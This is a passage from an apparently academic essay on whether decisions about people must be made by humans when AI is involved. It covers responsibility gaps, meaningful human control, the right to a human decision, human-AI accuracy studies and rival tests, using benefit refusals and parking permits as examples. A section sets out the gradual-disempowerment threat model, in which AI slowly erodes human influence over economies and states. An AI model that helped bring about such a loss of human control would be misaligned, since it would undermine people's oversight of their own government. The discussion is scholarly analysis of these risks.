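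One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve in the reactor's cooling system stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators thought the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

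A presidential commission called the operators' actions the major factor in turning an incident into a serious accident. It also criticised their training, the plant's procedures and the design of the control room. The operators made the accident worse, but they were responding fairly sensibly to what their instruments seemed to show. They could work the controls without knowing the effects, so they had much less control over the plant than their position suggested.

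This is a problem for any version of the principle that requires only that someone answer for a decision. A company can comply by putting someone in a position to be blamed. Blaker's blame-taker volunteers, but the official who signs refusals may not realise that taking the blame is part of her job until a newspaper takes up the man's case and the council announces, truthfully, that an official approved the letter.

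Whether it would be unfair to blame her depends on what she could have done. She deserves much of the blame if she had the file and enough time but didn't bother to read it. But if she had 400 letters to sign that day and no access to the files, the council has used her to shield itself from blame.

### Tracking and tracing

Avoiding both responsibility gaps and scapegoats requires giving a person enough control that it is fair to hold her responsible. Campaigners and many governments had called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons but lacked a detailed account of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They too hold that a person's mere presence isn't enough.

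Their account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to actions that people perform through machines, and propose two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
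- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, with a proper moral understanding of it.

The permit software fails the tracking condition in the man's case, because the council gives permits to help people who can't walk far, and the software didn't respond to the fact that he was one of them. It may also fail the tracing condition if nobody involved understands what it can and can't do.

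Suppose the supplier fixes the software so that it reads every letter correctly and applies the council's criteria. The head of department knows how it works, where it is likely to go wrong, and what losing a permit means to someone who can barely walk. The system now meets both conditions, and would still meet them if the council stopped asking officials to sign the letters, although no human would then consider any individual application.

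The two conditions therefore require much more than a named person. The person who answers for the decision has to understand the system, which rules out someone who merely takes the blame, and the machine has to act on reasons that people actually have. But the conditions don't require a human to decide each case. Nothing is lost if the criteria settle everything of value, because the council then made the decision when it adopted them. But something is lost if the criteria leave a question open, such as how to weigh an applicant's good days against his bad days. Software might learn from old files to weigh them much as the officials would have. It would be tracking the officials' reasons, but nobody would have weighed those reasons for this applicant.

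### Traceable to many people, judged by none

Walton (2026) makes a related objection in *The Decision No One Authored*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. His main example is a firm that trains a system on its hiring records to predict which applicants will be "high performers". The system ranks the applicants, and a recruiter decides whom to advance. She can override the ranking, and the firm can say exactly who signed off on each choice. Walton thinks the system naturally counts as meeting both the tracking and tracing conditions. Yet nobody has asked whether the definition of a high performer in those records is what the firm should want for this job.

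Walton concludes that there are two different gaps. In the gap Matthias described, nobody has a close enough connection to the outcome to be responsible for it. In the hiring case, the recruiter, the firm and the vendor all have such a connection, but none of them made the judgement that the choice of applicants depends on. If a hire goes badly, Walton expects the blame to run "downhill" to the recruiter, because she is the last to handle the decision and the easiest to replace.

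A defender of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that their account already condemns a system with a bad definition of merit, because such a system isn't tracking the *relevant* moral reasons. Walton answers that somebody still has to determine which reasons are relevant, and that neither condition requires anyone to have done so. He shows that this matters even when the definition is good with the example of software that sorts customer complaints by how likely they are to escalate. Nobody disputes what "escalate" means, but the operator follows the ranking without ever having decided how reliable a prediction should be before she acts on it.

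This second example is less convincing than the first. As with summaries, an unexamined standard matters little if any sensible standard would have given much the same result. In the hiring case, though, a reasonable definition of merit that gave less weight to sales figures and more to helping colleagues could have produced a different shortlist.

Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, had already described the problem in terms close to the principle's. Zeiser's worry about "decision ownership" is that when people decide with the help of AI, it can be hard to find anyone who owns the value judgements in the decision. This is most obvious when a machine recommends an action, but Zeiser thinks it can also happen when the machine only supplies information. As Walton reads Zeiser, the solution is for the decision-maker to be in a position to endorse the values that the system presupposes. Walton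 thinks this is too weak, and that somebody must actually have exercised judgement about those values.

Walton seems right that being able to endorse a value isn't enough. Someone may be able to endorse a definition of merit she has never thought about, just as an official may have time to read a file but sign it unopened. But a person can own a decision based on a standard she didn't create. Judges, for example, apply laws they didn't write. A recruiter who finds out what the system means by "high performer", considers whether it suits the job and decides to keep it has made that judgement her own.

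### Taking responsibility afterwards

When no one is responsible for a harm, someone may still be able to take responsibility for it afterward. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argued in 2022 that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they take responsibility for it, much as they can create an obligation by making a promise.

Kiener distinguishes this from an earlier proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, in which a military commander agrees in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever her autonomous weapons do. He objects that blame requires fault. The commander's agreement can't make it appropriate to blame her if she has done nothing wrong, and others can blame her without it if she has. This also explains what is odd about the man who is happy to take the blame, since his willingness doesn't affect whether he deserves it.

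According to Kiener, a person can take on an obligation to explain what happened. She may then also have to apologise, find out how the victims are doing, and take steps to prevent similar harm. He argues by analogy with promises. On a view he takes from the philosopher David Owens, promises bind because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. Someone who has been harmed has a similar interest. She wants somebody to *owe* her an explanation, so that she can insist on it or let the matter drop. If nobody owes her one, the harm looks like mere bad luck, and she has no say in what follows.

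Only people involved in developing or using the system can take responsibility for it, because an apology from a stranger would mean little. Often nobody has to take responsibility, so the gap may narrow without closing, although an employer could make doing so a condition of certain jobs. In a later paper, *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that the problem with AI is better described as an abundance of responsibility than as a gap.

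The official could accept all of these obligations and still be unable to answer when the man asks why she refused him a permit. She signed the letter because the queue was long and never had a reason for refusing him.

Kiener's account deals with part of this objection, because he thinks a person can answer for something that doesn't reflect her own judgement. She only has to owe an explanation, and she can look for one. This works well for the misread letter. She opens the file, sees that the doctor wrote 80, tells the man what went wrong, apologises, and sends him his permit. He would probably not ask for more.

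It works less well when the refusal depended on a value judgement. Suppose the doctor had written that the man could walk 60 metres on a bad day and 300 on a good one, and the software had refused him. With some effort, the official might establish that the software gave more weight to good days. That would explain what caused the refusal, but it wouldn't show that anybody had thought good days *should* count for more, or why.

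In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a post on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze asks for somewhat more. Goetze compares the people who build and use a system with parents, who should make amends for what their children do even when they couldn't have prevented it. Builders and users should be available to explain the system's decisions, and should replace it if its decisions can't be explained. The official then wouldn't have to promise explanations that don't exist. But the man couldn't tell from an accurate account of how the software weighed his good days whether it was right to weigh them that way.

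The official could try to supply the missing reason herself. To do so honestly, she would have to consider how much the good days should count and be willing to give him the permit if she concluded that the software was wrong. She would then be the first person to decide his application. If she upheld the refusal, that would be her own decision, but he would already have gone months without a permit because of a decision no human had made.

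Answering for a machine's decision therefore doesn't make it a human decision. If the principle rests on answering, it has to require that the person who answers can reopen the case and decide it again. Even then, only people who ask for an answer will get a human decision.

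## Why a human decision matters, what it costs, and rival tests

Someone who insists on a human decision may wait months for it. If software could have decided her case correctly in a second, she may have gained nothing by waiting.

AUSPUBLAW (2025), an Australian public law blog, discusses a Nevada plan for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits. The software uses hearing transcripts and evidence to recommend approving, denying or modifying a claim. A human referee then signs or revises the ruling, and the department investigates any disagreement. The goal was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes.

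Suppose a warehouse worker's employer moves her to night shifts, and she quits because her mother needs care at night. She qualifies for unemployment benefits only if she had "good cause" to leave. The software drafts a refusal and the referee signs it. If the five minutes include his review, he can't have read the transcript, since an hour's hearing runs to roughly 9,000 words. The refusal depends partly on facts, such as whether she asked for other shifts, and partly on a value judgement about whether caring for a parent is a good enough reason to leave a job.

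### What a human decision might protect

Most people would probably say that a human decides better, but this is a reason to want whichever decision-maker makes fewer mistakes, and that may be the machine. A human might catch the software's mistake, as the referee would if she noticed that the software had misread a passage in which the claimant did ask for day shifts. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells a similar story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, and she lost federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into it.

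The claimant may also feel that respect requires someone to hear her out. A referee who signs without reading shows her no respect. Huq doubts that humans always show people more respect than machines do. An official who judges a claimant in a few minutes can humiliate her, and he may dislike her. A machine is at least impersonal, and some people would rather disclose a debt or an addiction to software than to a stranger. Because claimants differ, this supports giving them a choice more than imposing a rule.

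Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that bad human decisions don't show that machines would do better, because deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. People disagree about whether software could take these considerations into account, and whether that would be enough to make automating the decision acceptable.

In "Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" (2019), the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer a reason for keeping human judges that is meant to hold even if machines become more accurate than people. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves. A juror knows that she could one day be the defendant. The referee could lose his own job and have to explain to another referee why he left, but software never could.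 Brennan-Marquez and Henderson suggest that courts will not be ready for robot jurors until they also have robot defendants.

This argument depends on a real chance that the roles could be reversed, not on the referee being kinder or more accurate. A referee with a secure job may feel little risk of ever needing the benefit. The legislators who wrote the rule could lose their jobs too. If they had said that caring for a parent counts as good cause, software that applied the rule would be applying a judgement made by people who are subject to that rule themselves. So the argument supports a human judge mainly where the rule leaves room for judgement. It has little bearing on birthday greetings, which don't involve judging anyone.

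The last reason is that people should control their own lives and their government. Whether the referee or the software decides, the claimant doesn't make this decision about her own life. She would gain more control from knowing the rule in advance, because she could then ask for day shifts before resigning.

Control over government is a better reason to require human decisions. Officials can refuse to carry out an order they think is illegal or cruel, even though software might apply the legislature's rules more faithfully. A government that needs hundreds of referees to stop people's benefits needs their cooperation, while one that uses software needs only the cooperation of the people who run it. That is a reason to keep many people involved in government, but it doesn't show that a person must make any particular decision to refuse benefits.

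### Weizenbaum's prohibition and Moor's reply

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, thought that some tasks should never go to computers, however well they performed. In a passage Moor quotes, he admitted that computers might sometimes reach "correct" decisions as judges or psychiatrists, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He saw computers as outsiders to human affairs, whose grounds for deciding couldn't suit the context.

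Moor replies that Weizenbaum confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from outside a tribe may treat its illnesses better than anyone in it, and a computer that never has an infection may be competent to recommend treatment for one. Moor's example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that used more than 200 rules to recommend antibiotics. Doctors could ask it why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

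He also asks what Weizenbaum means by "bases", which could be the computer's internal workings or the justifications it could offer. People trust one another's decisions every day without knowing the internal workings behind them. Nobody can know in advance that a computer's justifications will be bad. It might conceivably support a ruling with detailed precedents and an excellent theory of justice.

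Moor has the better argument about competence, because Weizenbaum said "always and necessarily" and one possible exception refutes that. But Weizenbaum's "ought not" can also be read as a claim about who is entitled to judge. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson supply the argument he would need for that claim. They object that a machine judge will never have to live under the rules it applies, and no evidence of its competence could answer that objection.

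### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR comes close to giving people a right to a human decision. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines four possible justifications for such a right:

- Human decisions might be more accurate across the population.
- The person affected has an interest in taking part and hearing reasons.
- The state should reason properly and consider each person individually.
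- Machine decisions might harm society more widely.

He finds that none of them supports a general right. On reasons, for example, he points out that police usually stop people in the street without giving an explicit justification, and the US Supreme Court usually gives none when it declines to hear a case. He would prefer a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality.

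One of his examples is Flint, Michigan, which had used a highly effective machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and went back to having people choose where to look, and they found defective pipes at a far lower rate. None of the reasons for having a human decide seems to help a resident whose dangerous pipe stays in the ground because a person chose the wrong street.

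The argument is weaker for the benefits refusal. Workers can dig up a pipe to see what it is made of, but no later discovery can confirm whether caring for a mother was good cause. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, a sympathetic essay in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese notes that Huq concedes machines might do worse than people at fundamental value choices. A right to a well-calibrated decision would therefore protect the claimant much better against a misread transcript than against a standard no person had considered.

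Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that this right "has failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity, but argues that the law should involve people before, after and above the loop, not only in it. For the benefits refusal, that might mean asking claimants what should count as good cause, hearing appeals and auditing the software.

### Moor's three maxims and his own rule

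Moor wanted a general limit on what computers may decide. He considered three "dubious maxims" and rejected each of them.

The first is that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. A computer that chose which shoe a person put on first would be a pointless intrusion, even if it chose competently. But if a computer's medical decisions saved many more lives than doctors' decisions did, the doctors' wish to keep deciding would be a poor reason to let patients die.

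The second maxim is that computers should never make decisions that humans can make more competently. Moor's counterexamples are some kinds of factory work and long space journeys, which may be so boring or dangerous that accepting somewhat worse decisions is better than making people do them. The same reasoning could justify somewhat worse decisions in a benefits office, though there the claimants would suffer from the worse decisions while the referees were spared the boredom.

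The third maxim, that humans must always be able to override a computer's decision, seemed to him the most reasonable. But he imagined computers that drive much more safely than people, with the accident rate soaring whenever passengers take over. There would then be a good moral argument against letting them do so. This is a problem for any version of the principle that relies on a veto, because a veto is worth having only if people use it well enough.

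Moor's own rule is that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. Among these values he lists promoting life and happiness, reducing suffering, and searching for truth. People judge everything else by these values, so if a computer changed them, people would have no further standard for judging the change. Moor says the rule doesn't restrict computers much, since people rarely change their basic values.

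Whether a value-laden summary already breaks this rule depends on what counts as deciding a priority. If a consultation tool merges two themes about access and pushes safety out of the minister's briefing, it complies on a narrow reading, because nobody's values change. But governments usually set priorities through thousands of budgets and rulings rather than by announcing that access matters more than safety, so a tool that groups every consultation in the same way could establish a priority that nobody chose. Software that refused every carer would have a similar effect, even if no legislator had ever ranked steady work above family.

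On a sensible reading, a machine breaks the rule when its choices add up to a lasting priority that no person has chosen or reviewed. A single summary will rarely do this, but a summariser that every department uses could. The widest reading, on which a machine breaks the rule whenever it weighs one value against another, would prohibit many harmless summaries.

In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggests a way to find the cases that need a person. She opposes banning machines that choose for people, partly because such machines already exist and partly because no government could enforce a ban. She would rather design them to recognise *hard choices*, in which each option is better in some respects, neither is better overall, and yet they aren't equally good. Her example is choosing between having children and devoting oneself to a career. If two options can't be compared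 at all, a machine may as well toss a coin, but Chang thinks nobody may settle a hard choice that way.

The claimant's case might well be hard in this sense, and a machine that classified it as hard could pass it to the referee as an open question instead of a draft refusal. This would use his time well, but he would then depend on the machine to identify hard cases. A machine that had learned from old files to refuse carers might classify this one as easy.

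### How accurate people are with AI

Some of the disagreement about human decisions concerns how well people decide, which researchers can test. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the final-decision version of the principle requires.

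The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The loss came from tasks that involved choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27). For tasks that involved creating something, g was 0.19, though that result could be due to chance.

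The results depended heavily on who was better to begin with. The table shows two tasks from one of these experiments, both with the same design and equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Compared with the AI alone, giving people the last word led to four fewer correct answers per hundred with the hotel reviews and 17 more with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people's ability to tell when to trust the machine depends on how good they are at the task themselves. If so, human decisions will lower accuracy more as machines improve.

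Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same pattern across 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers).

In "Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions" (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues found a particularly large gap between language models working alone and people using them. When the models received full descriptions of medical scenarios, they identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. Members of the public who consulted the same models did so in under 35%, no better than people without them. They lost accuracy partly because they often told the model too little, before they had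 any answer to judge.

There are reasons to be cautious about the averages. Picking the better of two noisy scores after the fact slightly biases the comparison against the combination. If people, AI and the combination were all equally good, and each score came from 50 participants' worth of data, the combination would still appear to trail by about 0.08. That could explain only part of the result. AI agents also did most of the reviewing for *AutoAnalysis*, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. *AutoAnalysis* included only peer-reviewed work, so many of the experiments probably used models that have since been replaced.

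These experiments also measured outcomes such as accuracy, speed and quality, so they can't show whether a referee is right about good cause, or what having a person consider it is worth to a claimant. But they suggest how to divide the work. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in the 2026 data when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the finding was exploratory and other differences between the experiments could explain it.

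Suppose the software finds the facts correctly in 95% of files, and referees who use it do so in 93%. If referees make the final finding, two more claimants in every hundred get a decision based on factual errors. None of the reasons for a human decision justifies those extra errors. For example, a referee who is wrong about whether a claimant asked for day shifts doesn't show her more respect. The software could find the facts, with a way for her to correct them, and the referee could spend his time deciding whether caring for her mother was good cause.

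### Handing over one step at a time

Blaker ends his essay by predicting that people will keep moving the "real" decision one step further, from remembering to writing and then to sending. Once a machine sends their messages too, they will say that nothing on social media was ever a real decision. He thinks organisations will describe each handover as freeing people for more "strategic" work, until humans resemble a royal family that presides while AI governs. Organisations will do this partly because they can measure the savings from automation but not the loss of agency.

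His argument shows a weakness in the principle. If people can redefine the "real" decision after every handover, every handover will pass the test, because there is always something left to call real. If each handover leaves a person with 90% of the influence she had before, no single step looks serious, but after ten she has only about 35% left (0.9¹⁰). These figures are invented, but they show why it matters whether an organisation compares itself with last year or with a fixed starting point.

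It is less certain whether this will happen. Moving to a higher level can increase a person's control. An accountant who stops adding up columns and starts planning the budget decides more if the budget determines what the organisation spends. But a monarch who signs every bill parliament passes decides almost nothing. To tell which position someone is in, one would have to see whether changing her decision would change what happens below her.

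Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, predict a similar outcome but attribute it more to competition than to changing habits. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. The second kind of influence is hard to notice because every society has had it.

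If AI can do most of the work, this influence weakens. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to those that don't. Workers who lose their wages also lose their power as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens, and the companies that pay those taxes can use their wealth to oppose laws that would slow them down. In the milder version of this future, people remain well off but direct a shrinking part of the economy, while in the worse one they can no longer afford land or energy.

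Every step towards this outcome could satisfy the principle. Each manager who replaces referees with software may have thought carefully about it and own the decision completely. Yet nobody would have decided that people in general should lose their influence over government. A test applied to one process at a time can't detect a loss that results from all of them together.

### Resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios attribute too much power to technology and too little to people. They include feedback that worsens the problem but none that would restrain it, and they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička expects possibly severe conflict over AI and doesn't claim that everything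 will turn out well.

The Flint case supports his view, because residents objected to a machine's choices and the city took the decision back. The example is somewhat uncomfortable, since the machine had been better at finding the pipes, but it shows that people don't always get used to handing a decision to a machine.

The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer that people might not, because the same economic pressures would affect the governments and cultures they would need in order to resist. The disagreement is about whether people would resist early enough, while governments still depended on them. A city that replaces a pipe-finding tool has many alternatives, but one that has had no trained referees for twenty years might not be able to take benefit decisions back.

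### People who ask a machine what to do

Until recently there was little evidence about how often people hand their own judgements to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million of its conversations with users from one week in December 2025. They looked for *value judgement distortion potential*, where a user leaves moral judgements to the AI, and *action distortion potential*, where a user leaves value-laden actions to it. In one example of the latter, a user asks for the exact wording of romantic messages and appears to send them unchanged.

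Severe cases were rare. Anthropic, which makes Claude, puts them at about 1 in 2,100 conversations for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Sharma and colleagues take 100 million conversations a day as a cautious figure for a large chatbot. At that volume, the rate for value judgements would mean nearly 48,000 severe cases a day. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of any kind, including for false beliefs.

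Most of these conversations show only a risk. In about 0.018% of all conversations, users seemed to have acted against their own values, and some later regretted sending a message, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed case in which a user's value judgements had changed in this way. But they looked for signs such as regret, which someone who had fully adopted the machine's values would not feel.

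Two findings fit Blaker's prediction. Users actively asked for these judgements and scripts, and rated the conversations more favourably than average. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may reflect a change in who leaves ratings or what they choose to rate. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two worked at Anthropic, so a check by someone with no stake in either would be useful.

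Asking for advice is much more common than obeying it blindly. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in about 6% of sampled conversations, people asked what they should do in their own lives, most often about health or careers. People mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals, in 22% of these conversations. The transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the people who mentioned no other support would have asked without Claude. Someone who asks whether to take a job and then ignores the answer is still making the decision themselves.

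### What would show that the slide is real

More use of AI wouldn't be enough to show that Blaker was right about the redefinition, since people might be handing over only what they don't care about. To test the claim, an organisation could record who settles each value-laden question today and compare later years with that record. If its 2026 rules listed "what counts as good cause" as a decision for referees and its 2030 rules called it data processing, Blaker would have been right.

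Better evidence would come from testing the people who remain. Every year, a benefits office could plant similar test files among referees' cases, each containing a fact that should change the ruling. If the referees caught 80% of these facts in 2026 but 30% in 2030, with files of the same difficulty, they would be presiding over more rulings without really deciding them. For private advice, researchers could randomly give some volunteers an AI's opinion on a dilemma and others only the relevant facts, then ask months later what they had done and whether they still endorsed it. If the first group kept choosing what the AI suggested against values they had stated beforehand, they would have handed over the decision as well as the work of thinking it through.

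None of this would confirm the larger claim by Kulveit and colleagues that governments and markets will stop responding to people they no longer need. Testing that claim would require comparing places where AI had replaced a lot of human work with places where it hadn't, to see whether public opinion still affected policy equally in both. If voters in the first group could still reverse an automation they disliked, that would count against the claim.

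### Other tests for the same refusal

If the principle is this hard to apply, another test might work better. The table compares the principle with four rivals. Its last four columns cover the four demands on a test: that it gives a verdict, separates cases that differ morally, lets outsiders check it, and tracks what matters.

| Test | Verdict on the refusal | Different cases it treats alike | What an outsider can check | What it protects |
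|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human owns the decision | Fails, because the referee didn't consider the case | A fair referee and a prejudiced one | Little, unless the office plants test files | Human judgement of her reasons |
| Proven competence | Can pass on the facts, but is unclear on good cause | Software that applies the legislature's standard and software that has picked up its own | Records of mistakes | Accuracy |
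| Reversibility | Passes if she gets the money before she misses her rent | Careful and careless refusals that the office quickly undoes | Time from refusal to repayment | Freedom from lasting harm |
| Right to contest | Passes if someone will decide the case afresh | Offices that make few mistakes and offices that make many | Appeal rules and results | Her chance to be heard |
| Human control of goals | Fails if no person decided whether caring for a parent counts | A refusal based on true facts and one based on a misread transcript | Published guidance | Self-government |

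Moor and Huq favour a test of *proven competence*. It works very well for whether the claimant asked for day shifts, because auditors can compare the software's findings with the recording. It works badly for good cause, where the standards are fuzzy. Auditors could examine the justifications, as Moor recommends, but they would have to use their own values.

The *reversibility* test allows a machine to decide as long as people can undo the result. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) includes reversibility among five criteria for how much autonomy to give AI in software security, along with the action's consequences and urgency, how easily people can verify it, and whether an attacker might interfere. For benefits, the test rightly treats a refusal that the office corrects in a week as less serious than one it corrects after an eviction. But on its own, the test would also let an office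 refuse people at random if the office paid them back promptly.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. This gives the claimant more control than a signature from someone who hasn't read her case, because she can explain about her mother to someone who has to respond. But like Cigna's appeals, it helps only the people who use it. They propose this right alongside rules for whole systems, and it should not be the only test.

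*Human control of goals* turns Moor's rule into a test. In software security, Ghanem would similarly have people keep accountability, the power to halt the system, and authority over the specification that machines must meet. For the refusal, an outsider can ask to see where somebody decided how much caring for a parent counts. If the software learned its answer from old files and nobody reviewed it, the refusal fails the test. If the guidance says that carers qualify, the software has misapplied it, and only a test of competence or an appeal would reveal that.

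The rival tests work better together. A benefits office could require proof that the software gets the facts right, a human decision about what counts as good cause, and an appeal to someone who can decide the case again. Claimants could check all three more easily than they could check what a referee was thinking. People could still dispute how accurate the software must be, but any serious test leaves some room for dispute.

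This combination sometimes still requires a human decision. As with the parking permits, the guidance may leave a question of value open, for instance by telling officials to consider "all the circumstances". Human control of goals and the principle then both require a person to decide how much this mother's care matters against this job.

The two approaches differ most when the remaining decisions require little judgment. Under a strict reading of the principle, Flint's pipe-finding tool would be unacceptable unless a person chose each place to dig. Under the combination, it would be acceptable once the city had decided which risks to tackle first and shown that the tool worked, as long as residents could ask for an inspection.
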